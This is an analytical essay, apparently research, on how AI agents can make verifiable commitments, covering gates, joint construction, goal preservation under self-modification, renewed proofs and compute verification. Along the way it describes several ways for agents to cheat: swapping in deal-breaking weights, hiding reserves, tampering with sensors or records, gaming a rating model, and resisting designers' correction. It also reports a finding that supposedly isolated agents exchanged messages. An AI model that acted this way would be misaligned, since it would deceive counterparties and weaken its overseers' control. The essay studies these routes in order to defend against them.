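The Airlock isolates A's agent but not A itself, which can still act through its staff and other computers. The family's passport is safe because the Airlock holds it and never shows its contents to the agent. But if the agency had kept a copy from last year's trip, it could send that copy to anyone. Even the isolated agent may leak information if its model runs on another company's servers, because that company then receives everything the agent reads. Ciliberto and colleagues say the parties must decide whether to accept this company as a recipient.

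The gate also enforces only what the parties wrote down. In one of the researchers' examples, a contract requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates, so every call passes and the trip is unusable. The fixed model that rates the hotels fills some gaps, but a hotel can write its description to get a high rating from that model. The researchers suggest having a second agent search for such loopholes before the parties sign, but they haven't tested this yet.

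Someone also has to set up the gate. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) for the Australian government, distinguishes settings by how much governance the organisations share. A marketplace operator can make every agent use the same gate as a condition of entry. On the open internet no central authority can require this, so A and B have to agree on a gate and a host for each deal.

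### A delivery and a truce

A sale of goods suits this approach well. B puts the price into escrow, and the Airlock releases it when a carrier that both sides trust confirms delivery. The Airlock can't make A deliver, since Ciliberto and colleagues guarantee only that forbidden things don't happen, not that the job gets done. But if A fails, B gets its money back. Suppose the wait costs B 5, so that a broken deal leaves it with 25 instead of 0. B should then sign if 50p + 25(1 − p) is at least 30, which requires p to be at least 0.2 instead of 0.6. In the earlier example, a substitute had a 0.2 chance of honouring the deal, so B could sign even if it were sure that A had already replaced W.

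A promise not to attack is much harder to enforce this way. In Fearon's example, striking first is worth 0.6 to either side, and an equal split without fighting is worth 0.5. The gate can't stop the strike, because neither side has put its weapons into anybody's custody. Each side could leave a deposit that it forfeits if it attacks. Any deposit above 0.1 would make attacking worth less than the equal split, as long as the custodian could hold on to the money during and after the fight.

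Deposits would do harm if the winner could seize both. The attacker wins with probability 0.7, so if each side deposited D, the attacker would gain D with probability 0.7 and lose D with probability 0.3. Striking first would then be worth 0.6 + 0.4D, so larger deposits would increase the incentive to attack.

Both sides could instead put the weapons behind the gate. But each would have to know that the other had not kept any back, and neither the contract nor its theorem can establish that. This problem would go away only if both sides could hand over everything they had, for instance to a new agent they built together.

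### Discretion within the contract

Even a well-drafted contract leaves the agent many choices. The travel agency's agent may book any hotel that fits the budget and has a rating of 7 or more. If two hotels qualify, the agent can choose the worse one because it pays a commission, and can still easily prove that the booking complies with every clause.

A proof about W can help here. The predicate P could be that, in a large set of fresh test cases with several acceptable hotels, W nearly always picks the one that suits the client best. The family would then know something that no clause in the contract covers. The agency could still add "prefer our partner hotels" to the prompt, and the Airlock would accept every resulting call, but this weakness matters much less here. Suppose the contract guarantees B a value of at least 35, W would raise this to 50 by making the remaining choices well,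 and a substitute would make them as badly as the contract allows. The deal is then worth 35 + 15q to B. Since B gets 30 by walking away, it should sign even if q is 0.

The Airlock could also raise q by running only the weights W, as with the attested programs in the previous section. Being unable to upgrade the agent matters little for a month's travel bookings, but over a contract of several years the family might do better with the agency's newer models, even though nobody has yet proved anything about those models' choices.

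## The case for building a new agent under joint observation

Attestation and proofs of inference both concern an agent that A built alone and keeps on its own premises. A and B could instead build a new agent together, watching each other throughout, and hand over to it everything either side would need to break the deal.

In *trade or merge?*, a 2008 message to a mailing list about advanced AI, Wei Dai reached this idea by comparing AI systems with companies. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade, but they have to pay for bargaining and contract enforcement, and they miss some deals because each side has private information. They can also merge, which avoids some of these costs but adds others, since the people who run the merged company have their own interests. Two AI systems could merge by building a third that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions (which score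 outcomes by how good they are) and then giving it all their information and assets. They would have to check the new AI only once, while building it. Dai adds that this seems much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running.

B can plausibly trust a new agent built under joint observation more easily than A's existing one. To trust the existing agent, B has to rule out everything A might have hidden in it, such as a second model, an unlisted network connection or an altered chip. A new machine starts out empty, so B only has to check the parts and files it watches go in.

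### Rebuilding an agent while the other side watches

In 2009 Dai described the procedure more fully and credited its core to Tim Freeman, who had suggested a way for one AI to prove its source code to another:

1. A and B agree on a program for the new agent to run.
2. They assemble a machine in a place where both can watch.
3. Both check that the machine loads the agreed program and nothing else.
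4. A transfers all its resources to the new agent and shuts down.

A's resources are whatever lets it affect the world, including money, computers, accounts and weapons. B can give A the same assurance by rebuilding itself while A watches, which leaves two new agents whose code both sides know. In Dai's variant, B transfers its resources to the same machine as A, and one agent acts for both. Dai called the underlying technique secure joint construction.

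If the two sides rebuild separately, A can keep its weights W secret. Like an attested program, the program both sides have read could check W against the commitment c and run only if they match. A's existing proof about W would then apply to the new agent.

Suppose A and B finish at noon and A's engineers load the fine-tuned weights W′ at 12:01, as in the attestation example. They would have to use another computer, which would no longer control the goods or the lorries. The check-to-use gap matters much less here, because both sides watched the new agent start and the old agent no longer has the means to act. So q, the probability that the checked agent decides the acts the deal covers, is close to 1.

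Dai conjectured that AI systems could reach the same agreements by reading each other's code as by merging. He reasoned that systems able to read each other's code would probably all adopt one decision procedure, and that many machines running one procedure amount to a single machine in several places. But tampering could affect the two arrangements differently. Suppose A rigs the sensors of its rebuilt agent so that B's agent seems to be cheating. A's agent then defects, as its unaltered code requires, while B's agent cooperates. If a joint machine received the same false reading, it would defect on behalf of both sides, and A would gain nothing.

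Dai acknowledged that he was assuming the necessary technology. Two AI systems can't currently make a processor from raw materials in front of each other, so they would have to buy one and would again depend on its manufacturer. To reduce the risk that A had rigged the processor, they could buy 20 and let B pick 19 at random to take apart. If A had rigged just one, that one would have a 5 per cent chance of ending up in the new machine. But this wouldn't expose a flaw that inspectors can't recognise.

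### A game with a construction service

Dai also described a simple game in which each player sends a program to a construction service. The service builds one machine for each distinct program, so two players who send the same program share a machine. Each player then decides whether to transfer its resources to a machine. If it does, the machine makes that player's moves; otherwise, the player makes its own.

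Suppose the moves are those of a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1. If only one player defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Both players submit this program:

> If every player has transferred its resources to this machine, cooperate for all of them. Otherwise, defect.

The table gives A's score for each combination of choices.

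| | B joins | B stays out and defects | B stays out and cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A joins** | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| **A stays out and defects** | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| **A stays out and cooperates** | 0 | 0 | 3 |

It is an equilibrium for both players to join. If they do, each gets 3. A player that instead stayed out, or transferred its resources to a machine with a different program, would get at most 1, because the shared program defects if either player is missing.

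It is also an equilibrium for both agents to stay out and defect. If B does this, A gets 1 whether it joins or does the same, so A has no reason to change. But as long as B's only options are those in the table, joining is never worse for A than staying out and defecting, and it is better if B joins.

Tennenholtz's model assumes that each player takes the action its program selects. In Dai's game, this is true because the machine holds the resources needed to make the moves once a player has joined.

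Dai came up with the game after a critic asked for a model simple enough to program, in which the players want to agree but nobody can establish this from their code. (By Rice's theorem, no general method can decide such questions about how arbitrary programs behave.) The critic also wanted an example that didn't depend on two programs having identical text. The game partly meets the request. The players don't have to understand each other's existing code, only agree on one new program, and they can choose one that is easy to analyse. But the service still compares texts, and one extra space would make it build two machines. This is less serious than in Tennenholtz's game, because players who see two machines can keep their resources and submit again. More seriously, the game assumes a trustworthy service, and building one is most of the practical problem.

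### Agreeing on what to build

The joint machine enforces an agreement but doesn't help the two sides reach one. Many programs would be stable in the game above. For example, the machine could toss a coin, cooperate for both players on heads, and on tails defect for A while cooperating for B. A would then average 4 and B 1.5. This is more than the 1 B gets without a deal, so B would join if this were the only program on offer. A and B therefore have to bargain over which program to submit.

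Dai (2008) pointed out in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* that merging by averaging utility functions can also fail. He imagined one AI that wants at least 60 per cent of the accessible universe turned into paperclips and another that wants at least 60 per cent turned into staples. Each values success at 1 and anything less at 0. Suppose a merged AI would have a 90 per cent chance of success if it tried for paperclips and an 80 per cent chance if it tried for staples. To maximise the sum of the two utilities, it would always make paperclips. The staple AI can foresee this, so it refuses to merge, and the two might end up in a war that ruins both.

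A coin toss would give the paperclip AI a 45 per cent chance of success and the staple AI 40 per cent, which both might accept. But the toss has an expected total of 0.85, while making paperclips without a toss has 0.9, so an AI that maximised the total would never toss the coin. Dai concluded that two AI systems that are rational by the standards of ordinary decision theory might agree to merge only into one that isn't rational by those standards.

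One later suggestion was to draw the weights at random once and then build an ordinary maximiser with those weights. If A and B draw before they transfer their resources, the loser has a strong incentive to back out, so they would have to transfer everything first and let the machine make the draw.

Differences in belief cause similar trouble. In Dai's second example, two AI systems find a safe with a combination lock, and each attempt to open it costs a dollar. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best other use of a dollar at 2. Each is 90 per cent sure of a different combination. Acting separately, each would try its combination, because the expected value of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 is more than 2. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45 per cent chance, making an attempt worth only 1.35, so it would try neither. Both AIs would foresee this and refuse to merge.

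The program in Dai's construction game doesn't have to maximise anything, so the two players could instruct the machine to try both combinations. Dai later gave up the averaging approach in favour of cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide the gains from an enforceable agreement so that everyone has enough reason to take part.

### Going first

One side may have to transfer its resources before the other. If A goes first and the machine cooperates using only A's resources, B can keep its own, defect and collect 5, leaving A with nothing. They could transfer the resources in small steps, but each step would still put something at risk, and some resources, such as a legal privilege, can't be divided.

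Dai's answer was to program the machine so that if only one agent transfers, it acts exactly as that agent would have acted. It carries out the joint plan only when both have transferred. In the game's simple version of this program, if A joins and B stays out and defects, the machine defects for A, and A gets the same 1 as before.

Agents that are rebuilt separately can use the same rule. Each new agent keeps its predecessor's goals and methods and adds only a promise that takes effect once the other side has rebuilt too. Dai thought the rule was easier to see with one machine, because with two, each must also reliably verify what the other has done.

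The rule can expose a party's secrets. To act exactly as A would have acted, the machine must contain A's way of making decisions, including A's walk-away price, and B is entitled to inspect the machine. A could supply this part as a sealed file that the machine opens only if B fails to transfer. B would then have to make sure the machine could never open the file in other circumstances.

### The old agent and its reserves

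*Proof of Collusion* describes the worry that an AI could create a second AI that is cooperative and easy to understand, prove things about it, then ignore it and defect. One remedy raised in the discussion is to prove that the two are the same agent, using protected hardware, audits of chip factories and proofs about chip designs. Secure joint construction makes it less important whether they are the same, because an old agent that has really given up its resources can keep running without doing much harm.

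The agent may not have given up all its resources. Some are hard to give up because it can keep a copy, as with a weapon design or a customer list, and others are easy to hide.

Suppose A secretly keeps a share r of its resources and transfers the rest. The joint machine records a complete transfer and cooperates. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the scores be proportional to the resources behind each move. A gets 3 on the part it transferred and 5 on the part it kept, for a total of

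3(1 − r) + 5r = 3 + 2r,

while B gets 3(1 − r). If A hides a tenth, A gets 3.2 and B gets 2.7. B still does much better than the 1 it would get without the machine, so it might go ahead even if it suspected a small reserve.

But B can hide resources too. If B hides a share s, A's score rises at a rate of 2 − s as A hides more. This rate is always positive, so A does best by hiding everything, and the same is true for B. If nobody can find hidden reserves, both score 1, as in the original prisoner's dilemma.

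Suppose B transfers everything and has a chance d of finding A's reserve before the machine makes its moves. If B finds it, the machine defects and A gets 1. Hiding then benefits A only if (1 − d)(3 + 2r) + d is more than 3, which means d must be less than r/(1 + r).

| Share A hides | A's score if B doesn't find it | Chance of discovery that removes A's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 9% |
| 0.25 | 3.5 | 20% |
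| 0.5 | 4 | 33% |

These figures are fairly encouraging, because larger reserves are usually easier to find. If A and B started out equal and A hid a tenth of its resources, the joint machine would also have 19 times as many resources as the old agent. One supporter of joint construction argues that the predecessors don't need to shut down, because the new agent could cooperate more effectively with both sides and so would outcompete them.

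Proportional scores are less realistic for weapons. If a tenth of A's arsenal were enough to destroy the joint machine or seize what it holds, hiding that tenth might be worth the full 5. A would then hide it unless B had at least a 50 per cent chance of finding it. B would therefore need a far more thorough search in a truce than in a commercial deal, and hidden computers and copies of an agent are difficult to find.

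### Owners who stay behind

Dai's AI systems are parties in their own right, so they can give up everything and shut down. A company that negotiates through an agent can shut the agent down, but it still has its staff, bank accounts and other computers.

A company would probably also want to be able to correct the new agent. Researchers call an AI corrigible if humans can shut it down or change how it works. In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argues that a corrigible AI seemingly couldn't merge with one that isn't corrigible, or isn't corrigible in the same way. If A's owners kept an off switch for the joint agent, they could also override the deal by using it after B had transferred its resources. Without the switch, they would have to trust an agent they couldn't correct. The two sides could fit a switch that needs a key from each, but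 then either could block a repair that the other badly wanted.

For companies, a more practical version is to transfer only the assets that a deal concerns. Two firms could put a warehouse and some money under the control of an agent they had built together, much as firms already do in joint ventures. Neither firm could then misuse the warehouse by replacing its own agent. This works well if the transferred assets are the only ones that either firm could use to break the deal. A promise to keep information confidential doesn't meet that condition, because both firms would still know the secret after the new agent took over.

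## Whether a self-modifying agent would keep the proved property

Proofs of inference, attestation, gates and joint construction all restrain A's agent from outside. B could rely on them less if the agent itself ensured that each later version still satisfied P. Any substitute the agent chose would then be as reliable as W. For those substitutes, s would equal h in the formula p = qh + (1 − q)s, and B would have little reason to care how often the agent changed.

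### Why an agent would protect its goals

*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. An agent that wants to win at chess has a reason to keep that goal, because it can expect fewer wins if its later self stops caring about chess. Omohundro called this a drive, meaning a tendency that appears unless designers counteract it, and he allowed that some exceptional systems would want to change their goals.

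Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalized the argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) and found that it holds only for some agents. In their model, each action combines a move in the world with a choice of the policy (the rule for selecting actions) or the utility function that the agent will use next. The agent can therefore rewrite itself completely at any step.

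Their example is a chess agent that discovers a command for resetting its utility function to the maximum score of 1, whatever happens on the board. Suppose it now wins 60 per cent of its games, and would win 5 per cent after the reset because it would stop trying. Whether it runs the command depends on how it values the future:

| Kind of agent | How it values a change to itself | Value of no change | Value of the reset |
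|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have afterwards | 0.6 | 1 |
| Ignorant | By its current utility function, without foreseeing that it will play differently | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Realistic | By its current utility function, foreseeing that it will play worse | 0.6 | 0.05 |

The hedonistic agent changes its goal, the ignorant agent might change its goal by accident, and the realistic agent keeps its goal. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function. Switching to a worse policy would make an action worth less than the same action without the switch, so an optimal agent wouldn't switch. An earlier proof in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) covered agents that modify themselves only for a strict improvement. The newer proof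 also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

The theorem assumes that the agent correctly predicts what each modification would do, but the smaller models that ruined themselves in Fan and colleagues' experiments plainly didn't. It also covers only situations that the agent's own choices lead to. So if the agent would never sign a loss-making contract, its successor may handle such contracts badly, which becomes a problem if A's sales staff sign one.

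More importantly for B, "just as good" means just as good by the agent's utility function. If the agent doesn't care whether B's plans stay secret, a successor that leaks them scores the same as one that keeps them secret. The agent may adopt either, so P can be lost even if nobody gains from losing it.

### Promises are different from goals

Suppose the agent's only goal is A's profit. A deal with B is worth 10 to A if A ships the goods, 25 if A takes the payment and keeps the goods, and 0 if B refuses to sign. A has proved that the committed weights, W, always ship. After B pays, keeping W is worth 10 and installing W′, which keeps the goods, is worth 25, so the agent installs W′ without any change in its goal.

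The theorem doesn't prevent this, because it assumes that the starting policy is already the best one for the agent's utility function. Once B has paid, shipping the goods isn't the most profitable policy. The assumption fails when the agent would gain by breaking its promise, and those are the cases for which B wanted a commitment.

The proof does not cover W's decision to install W′, even though W is supposed to keep its agreements. A proved only that W ships the goods when its options are to ship or not ship. A network could meet that condition and still choose "install W′" when that option is available. To rule this out, P would also have to cover decisions about editing, replacement and delegation.

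Goal preservation protects B if the agent values keeping agreements for its own sake. Suppose the agent's utility is A's profit minus a penalty F of 20 whenever A's side breaks a deal. Breaking the deal is then worth 25 − 20 = 5, less than the 10 from honouring it. After B has paid, the agent might consider deleting F from its utility function. A realistic agent would judge that change by its current utility function, which still contains F. It would foresee that its later self would break the deal, value that outcome at 5, and leave F in place.

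A proof about such an agent would have to establish quite a lot:

- F is larger than anything A could gain from a breach. In the earlier example the gain could be as much as 40, so an F of 20 would fail for half the possible values.
- F applies to a breach by anyone acting for A. If it applies only to the agent's own acts, the agent can build or hire a helper to break the deal.
- F depends on the breach itself, and not on the agent's records of it. Everitt and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't stop a chess agent from tampering with the program that reports the state of the board. An agent that merely disliked seeing a breach in its records could edit the records.
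- The agent foresees the effects of changing itself and values them by its current utility function.

A large neural network has no entry labelled F that a proof could check. With current methods, P would have to be W's score on a varied set of new cases in which W can edit itself, appoint a successor or hire a helper.

Some agents might keep promises without an F. Under updateless decision theory, an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it learned which situation it was in. Suppose B can tell perfectly whether an agent is the kind that ships. A policy of shipping is then worth 10 and a policy of cheating is worth 0, because B won't sign with a cheat, so an updateless agent ships even after B has paid. But if B always signs with honest agents and mistakenly signs with a share y of the cheats, cheating is worth 25y, which is more than 10 when y is above 0.4. Such an agent is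 therefore reliable only towards partners who are good at telling honest agents from cheats. A proof about its weights could help partners do this, and so help make the agent reliable.

### Trusting a successor's reasoning

Even an agent that wants to preserve P has to judge whether a proposed successor would preserve it too. *Seeking Collaborators*, a research plan, calls a set of properties "tiling" if agents that have them will avoid changing them through self-modification. The name refers to one agent building the next in a repeating pattern.

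*Self-modification as a game theory problem* treats trust in a successor and trust in a negotiating partner as the same problem, because in both cases an agent has to rely on another that is too complex to predict in full. A comment in the discussion points out that an agent building a successor, unlike one negotiating with a partner, can inspect the other closely in a test environment, so nobody can show it fake source code. It therefore avoids the negotiator's problem of deception, but still has to understand the successor it inspects.

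Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied this problem in 2013 for agents that act only when they have proved that an act will achieve their goal. Suppose such an agent wants to hand over to a successor that follows the same rule. It can't work out every future decision in advance, so it tries to prove in general that the successor will act only on what it has proved, and that whatever the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem prevents it from proving the second claim. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains, a consistent formal system (a set of axioms and rules of proof that includes ordinary arithmetic) can prove "if this system proves A, then A is true" only when it can already prove A.

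The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If the system proves L, then A is true." Suppose the system has shown that a proof of A would make A true. It can then reason as follows:

1. If L has a proof, the system can also prove that L has a proof.
2. Putting that together with L gives a proof of A.
3. A proof of A would make A true, so if L has a proof, A is true.
4. Step 3 is the sentence L, so the system has now proved L.
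5. L therefore has a proof, and A is true.

By Löb's theorem, a system that proves "if A is provable, then A is true" also proves A. A system that trusted all its own proofs would therefore prove even "0 = 1", which would make it inconsistent. The same theorem lets two copies of DupocBot cooperate, but here it stops an agent from approving a successor that reasons as powerfully as it does. The agent can approve a successor with a weaker proof system, but then each generation is weaker than the last.

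Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, restores some of this trust with a notion weaker than truth. He calls a statement "assertible" if it has a perfect rational justification, and constructs systems that can prove that all their own theorems are assertible. These systems avoid the contradiction because they have no general rule for inferring A from "A is assertible". Weaver instead lets the agent take any action on a proof that A is assertible that it could take on a proof of A.

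This works for an assistant that only proves theorems, because the agent can act on the assistant's results without checking each proof. It is harder for a successor that acts for itself, because the agent has to approve all the successor's future judgements at once. Weaver's simpler remedy is to let the successor think but not act, which for a self-modifying machine could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

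Weaver's other remedy gives each agent in the line a slightly different standard. The first agent may act if it can prove that success is assertible κ₁ times over ("it is assertible that it is assertible that…"), and the second needs κ₂ = κ₁ − 1 layers. Approving a successor uses up one layer, so each agent can approve the next. If κ₁ were 5, the line would end after five successors. His axioms don't give the κs definite values, so the line can continue indefinitely. He concedes this is a nonstandard solution and thinks a standard one is unlikely to exist.

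A comment on *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* suggests a weaker requirement, under which the agent checks only that its successor acts on proofs in the same proof system and builds only successors with the same restriction. The agent could confirm this by reading the successor's code, but no successor could ever adopt a better proof system.

Löb's theorem is a smaller obstacle for agents that don't require proof. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Armstrong with observing that the theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Using several versions of updateless decision theory, they sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility would preserve their properties. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead proposes two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the theorem.

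Agents built on language models don't prove theorems before they act, so they would judge a successor by testing it. Their mistakes would accumulate with each update. If each weekly update has a 99 per cent chance of preserving P, the chance that P still holds after a year is 0.99^52, or about 59 per cent.

### A chain of renewed proofs

B can avoid relying on the agent's judgement of its successors. Whether a particular set of weights passes a particular test is a matter of calculation, and B can check a proof of the result without trusting anything that the new weights "believe". Löb's theorem doesn't get in the way, because nobody has to show that the successor's reasoning is sound in general. A and B could agree on this procedure when they sign:

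1. Before A uses new weights W₂, it publishes a commitment c₂ together with a hash of the previous entry in the chain.
2. B or an auditor draws fresh test cases, and A proves that W₂ satisfies P on them.
3. If the proof is valid, B accepts messages from W₂ and stops accepting messages from W.
4. If A offers no valid proof, W stays in force.

B consents in advance to any upgrade that satisfies P, whereas with proofs of inference alone, A needed B's consent for every upgrade. In the three-weight example, A could have replaced (2, −1, 1) with (3, −1, 1), since it would still keep its agreements, but not with (2, −1.5, 1). If A skipped the procedure and used the faulty weights, the chain would have no entry for them.

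B would notice the missing entry only if it could also link the agent's acts to the chain, such as through a proof of inference with each message or a key that only the measured program can use. A could also show different chains to different customers, so the entries should go into a public log or carry B's signature. Each entry needs to cover the prompt and the surrounding code as well as the weights.

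Repeated testing gives a faulty model more chances to be accepted. A single model with a 0.5 per cent failure rate would almost certainly fail the earlier test of 1,400 fresh cases, but if A submitted such a model every night for a year, it would have about a 28 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted. The auditor can prevent this by fixing a total error budget, which limits the overall probability of wrongly accepting a model, and giving each submission a smaller share than the last. Suppose the budget is 0.1 per cent and submission number k gets a fraction 1/(k(k + 1)) of it. These shares never add up to more than the whole budget, however many submissions there are. The first submission then needs about 1,500 cases and the 365th about 3,700, so the number of cases grows slowly. Rejected submissions have to count as well, or A could keep submitting models until one passed by chance.

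### Two systems that gate their own changes

A comment on *Seeking Collaborators* suggests that it may be easier to prove things about a powerful AI if part of its learning procedure stays fixed. Two systems published in July 2026 take roughly this approach.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026), from a group at JPMorgan Chase, describes a system that keeps its base language model frozen. The agent can change only the harness (the code and settings around the model) and the odds used to draw one of a few short strategy instructions to add to the prompt. Controllers outside the agent accept or reject each change, and they can also decide that no acceptable solution exists. Each decision produces a certificate that records the evidence and how much of a fixed error budget the decision used.

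The system tests a change to the harness by running the old and new versions on the same tasks with matching random seeds. It computes a cautious lower estimate of the improvement, using a statistical method that stays valid however often anyone checks the results. It then subtracts a correction, because changing an agent can also change the data used to evaluate it. For example, a negotiating agent that became tougher would receive different offers. If the lower estimate is 0.03 and the correction is 0.02, the remaining improvement is 0.01 and the gate admits the change.

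The researchers tested the system on 52 real software problems. The full system solved 28 with one base model and 34 with another, compared with 24 and 29 for a control whose extra mechanisms did nothing. These were single runs, so some of the difference may be due to chance. The live runs also left out the gate for harness changes because it took too long, so they didn't test the part that matters most to B.

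The statistical guarantees are uncertain too. The underlying theorems assume data that the learner doesn't influence, but a self-modifying agent generates much of its own. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* acknowledges that whether the guarantees hold here is a conjecture. The certificates also measure success at tasks rather than P, and A keeps the ledger. For the certificates to support a bargain, the gate would have to measure P, and B or an auditor would have to run it.

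*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) focuses more on keeping fixed rules intact as a system grows. In its runtime, Antahkarana, developers write the acceptance tests for a feature before they write the feature, and every change must also pass all the earlier tests. The system may tighten its policy automatically, but only a human can loosen it. The part that proposes improvements can't edit the tests used to evaluate them. The system records each decision in a chain of hashes.

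The central rule is that no action takes place without a single-use token from a control program. Soni modelled this part of the system as a small state machine with 291 reachable states and had a program check the rule in every one. He also ran the checker on deliberately broken versions to make sure it could detect violations. Over six further releases, the test suite grew from 122 tests to 563, and the original safety rules held without modification. In a trial on real hardware, a small model raised its accuracy from 20 to 70 per cent by adopting a strategy it had proposed. The gate rejected one candidate that only made the model more confident and another that made it less accurate.

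This is encouraging evidence that a fixed set of rules can survive many changes. Soni acknowledges that the checks cover a simplified model of the control logic and leave out everything the system has learned. He also acknowledges that all the results come from his own tests, and that surviving past releases doesn't prove the rules will survive future ones. The human who may loosen the policy is also a problem for B, because in a negotiation that human works for A.

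### Retraining by the party that holds the weights

Everitt and colleagues restrict their theorem to changes that the agent makes to itself, which excludes changes by others, such as its creator. It therefore doesn't cover most of the substitutions A could make. However strongly W is disposed to keep agreements, A's engineers can retrain or delete the weights, which are a file on A's disk. W can refuse a request only while it is running, and the engineers can change the file without making a request.

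Let u be the share of substitutions that the agent makes itself, and suppose it always chooses substitutes as reliable as W. Then

p = qh + (1 − q)(uh + (1 − u)s).

With h = 1, s = 0.2 and q = 0.25, this comes to 0.4 + 0.6u. B needs p to be at least 0.6, so it should sign if u is at least one third. u might be that high if A is honest and its agent rewrites itself every night. If A wants to break the deal, its staff will make the change, and u will be close to 0.

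An agent could protect P from A only if it could keep A's engineers away from its weights. Everitt and colleagues list this as a drawback of realistic agents, because an agent given the wrong utility function will resist its designers' attempts to correct it. Few companies would knowingly deploy an agent that could lock them out, and B might not want them to, since the agent's errors would be equally hard to correct. Dai's AI systems, by contrast, are parties in their own right. If an agent has no owner and controls its own weights, u is 1, and a proof that it values agreements in the right way could bind it with much less outside enforcement.

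### Evidence that would settle the question

Researchers have measured whether self-modifying agents get better at their tasks, but rarely whether they still satisfy earlier guarantees. The survey *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026) identifies measuring self-improvement well enough for governance as the field's most neglected area.

An experiment on promises would be fairly simple to set up. Researchers could give agents a tested property P, a deal to carry out, and the kind of access to their own weights that Fan and colleagues gave their model. After the agents had signed, the researchers would make it profitable to break the deal. A control group would face the same temptation without being able to edit themselves, delegate or appoint successors. If 1 per cent of the control group and 5 per cent of the other group broke their deals, about 300 deals in each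 group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Agents that recognised the test might behave better than they would in a real deal, so a low rate of breaches would be weaker evidence than a high one.

A second experiment would measure how often P survives ordinary retraining by a party that isn't trying to remove it. Companies that update their models regularly already have the successive versions and could run the same fresh test cases on each. If P nearly always survived, B could assume a fairly high s for routine upgrades and would need outside enforcement mainly against deliberate cheating.

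## Whether everything else a party runs must be accounted for

Suppose every later version of A's agent keeps P, and B can check which version is running. A could still run a second model on another computer. That model might read B's confidential plans or advise A's managers on which promises to break, and none of this would change the evidence about the first computer.

A can prove with a single example that W runs somewhere, such as an attestation report or a reply with a valid proof. To prove that nothing else acts for A, A would have to list every computer it controls, show what each one does, and show that the list is complete. Completeness is the hardest to show, because B can't demand a report from a computer it doesn't know about.

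### Which deals need the negative claim

The insurer in the earlier examples promises its customers that the audited model will judge every claim. If a decision takes effect only with a proof of inference showing that this model made it, the customers don't need to know what else the insurer runs. The insurer can run fifty other models, since none of them can deny a claim.

Suppose B hires A to design a part and hands over confidential plans for the product it has to fit. A promises that W will design the part and that nobody will use the plans for anything else. B can check the first promise by asking for a proof with the design. But if a second model reads the plans and helps A undercut B's prices, B is harmed even though W never signed anything. So this deal also needs the negative claim.

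In general, B needs the negative claim when a forbidden act would have its effect whoever carried it out.

| A's promise | Does B need the negative claim? | Undeclared computing that could break the promise |
|---|---|---|
| W will judge every insurance claim | No, if decisions without a proof have no effect | No amount |
| Nobody will use B's plans except to design the part | Yes | One computer, or none if a person reads the plans |
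| W alone will decide A's prices | Yes | One chip, or none if a person decides |
| A won't train a model as capable as the best in the world | Yes | Thousands of chips for months |

The second model may be W itself, because weights are a file that A can copy. A hidden copy can't sign messages if the signing key never leaves the attested machine, but A can test a thousand versions of a briefing on it, then give the official agent the version that most often leads W to break the deal.

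Even an honest owner can be wrong about what its agents are doing. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages during a security evaluation in July.

Proofs and attestation reports give B good reason to trust a mechanism, but no information about what A does elsewhere. Similarly, a shop owner can test her till until she is sure that it records every sale that goes through it, but no test of the till would reveal that her assistant also sells goods for cash and pockets the money. If she suspects this, she can do a stocktake, comparing the goods that came in with the goods recorded as sold. The equivalent for AI is to compare A's computing capacity with the computation A has accounted for.

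### Recording and rechecking the work

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists facts that inspectors could verify now or soon, including how much computing power a developer has, where it is, and how the developer divides it between training and inference. These facts are useful for an inventory, but B also has to know what work the chips did.

Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a way to find out, designed for rival states such as the United States and China. It is a working paper, and Cankaya asks readers to point out its mistakes. He considers the hardest violation to detect to be the secret use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose, which is close to the problem of a hidden copy of W. With A as the owner of the data centre and B as the inspector, the system would work like this:

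1. A arranges its declared machines in groups, for instance of a few hundred AI chips each, so that data can enter or leave a group only through monitored cables.
2. A device called a network tap copies the data passing through each cable, hashes it in slices, and sends B only the hashes. A keeps the data and writes a manifest, a list of what the hashed data contained.
3. Later, B picks some of the hashes at random. A has to put the matching data into a sealed room in its own data centre, along with the weights and settings that produced it.
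4. Computers in the room repeat the declared calculation, compare the result with the recorded output, and check whether the work followed the agreed rules.
5. Only a short verdict leaves the room.

If A ran a secret job and sent the results out through a cable, B would already have a hash of those results. When B challenged that hash, A would need an innocent calculation that produced exactly the same data. B can also challenge old hashes years later with better software, so A would have to anticipate methods that don't exist yet.

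B can learn a lot from a small sample. If a share p of the work breaks the rules, the chance that n random checks all miss it is (1 − p)^n, which is 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. *If you can't trust, then verify* explains that 300 checks without a failure therefore give B 95 per cent confidence that less than 1 per cent of the work broke the rules. The number of checks B needs doesn't grow with the size of the data centre.

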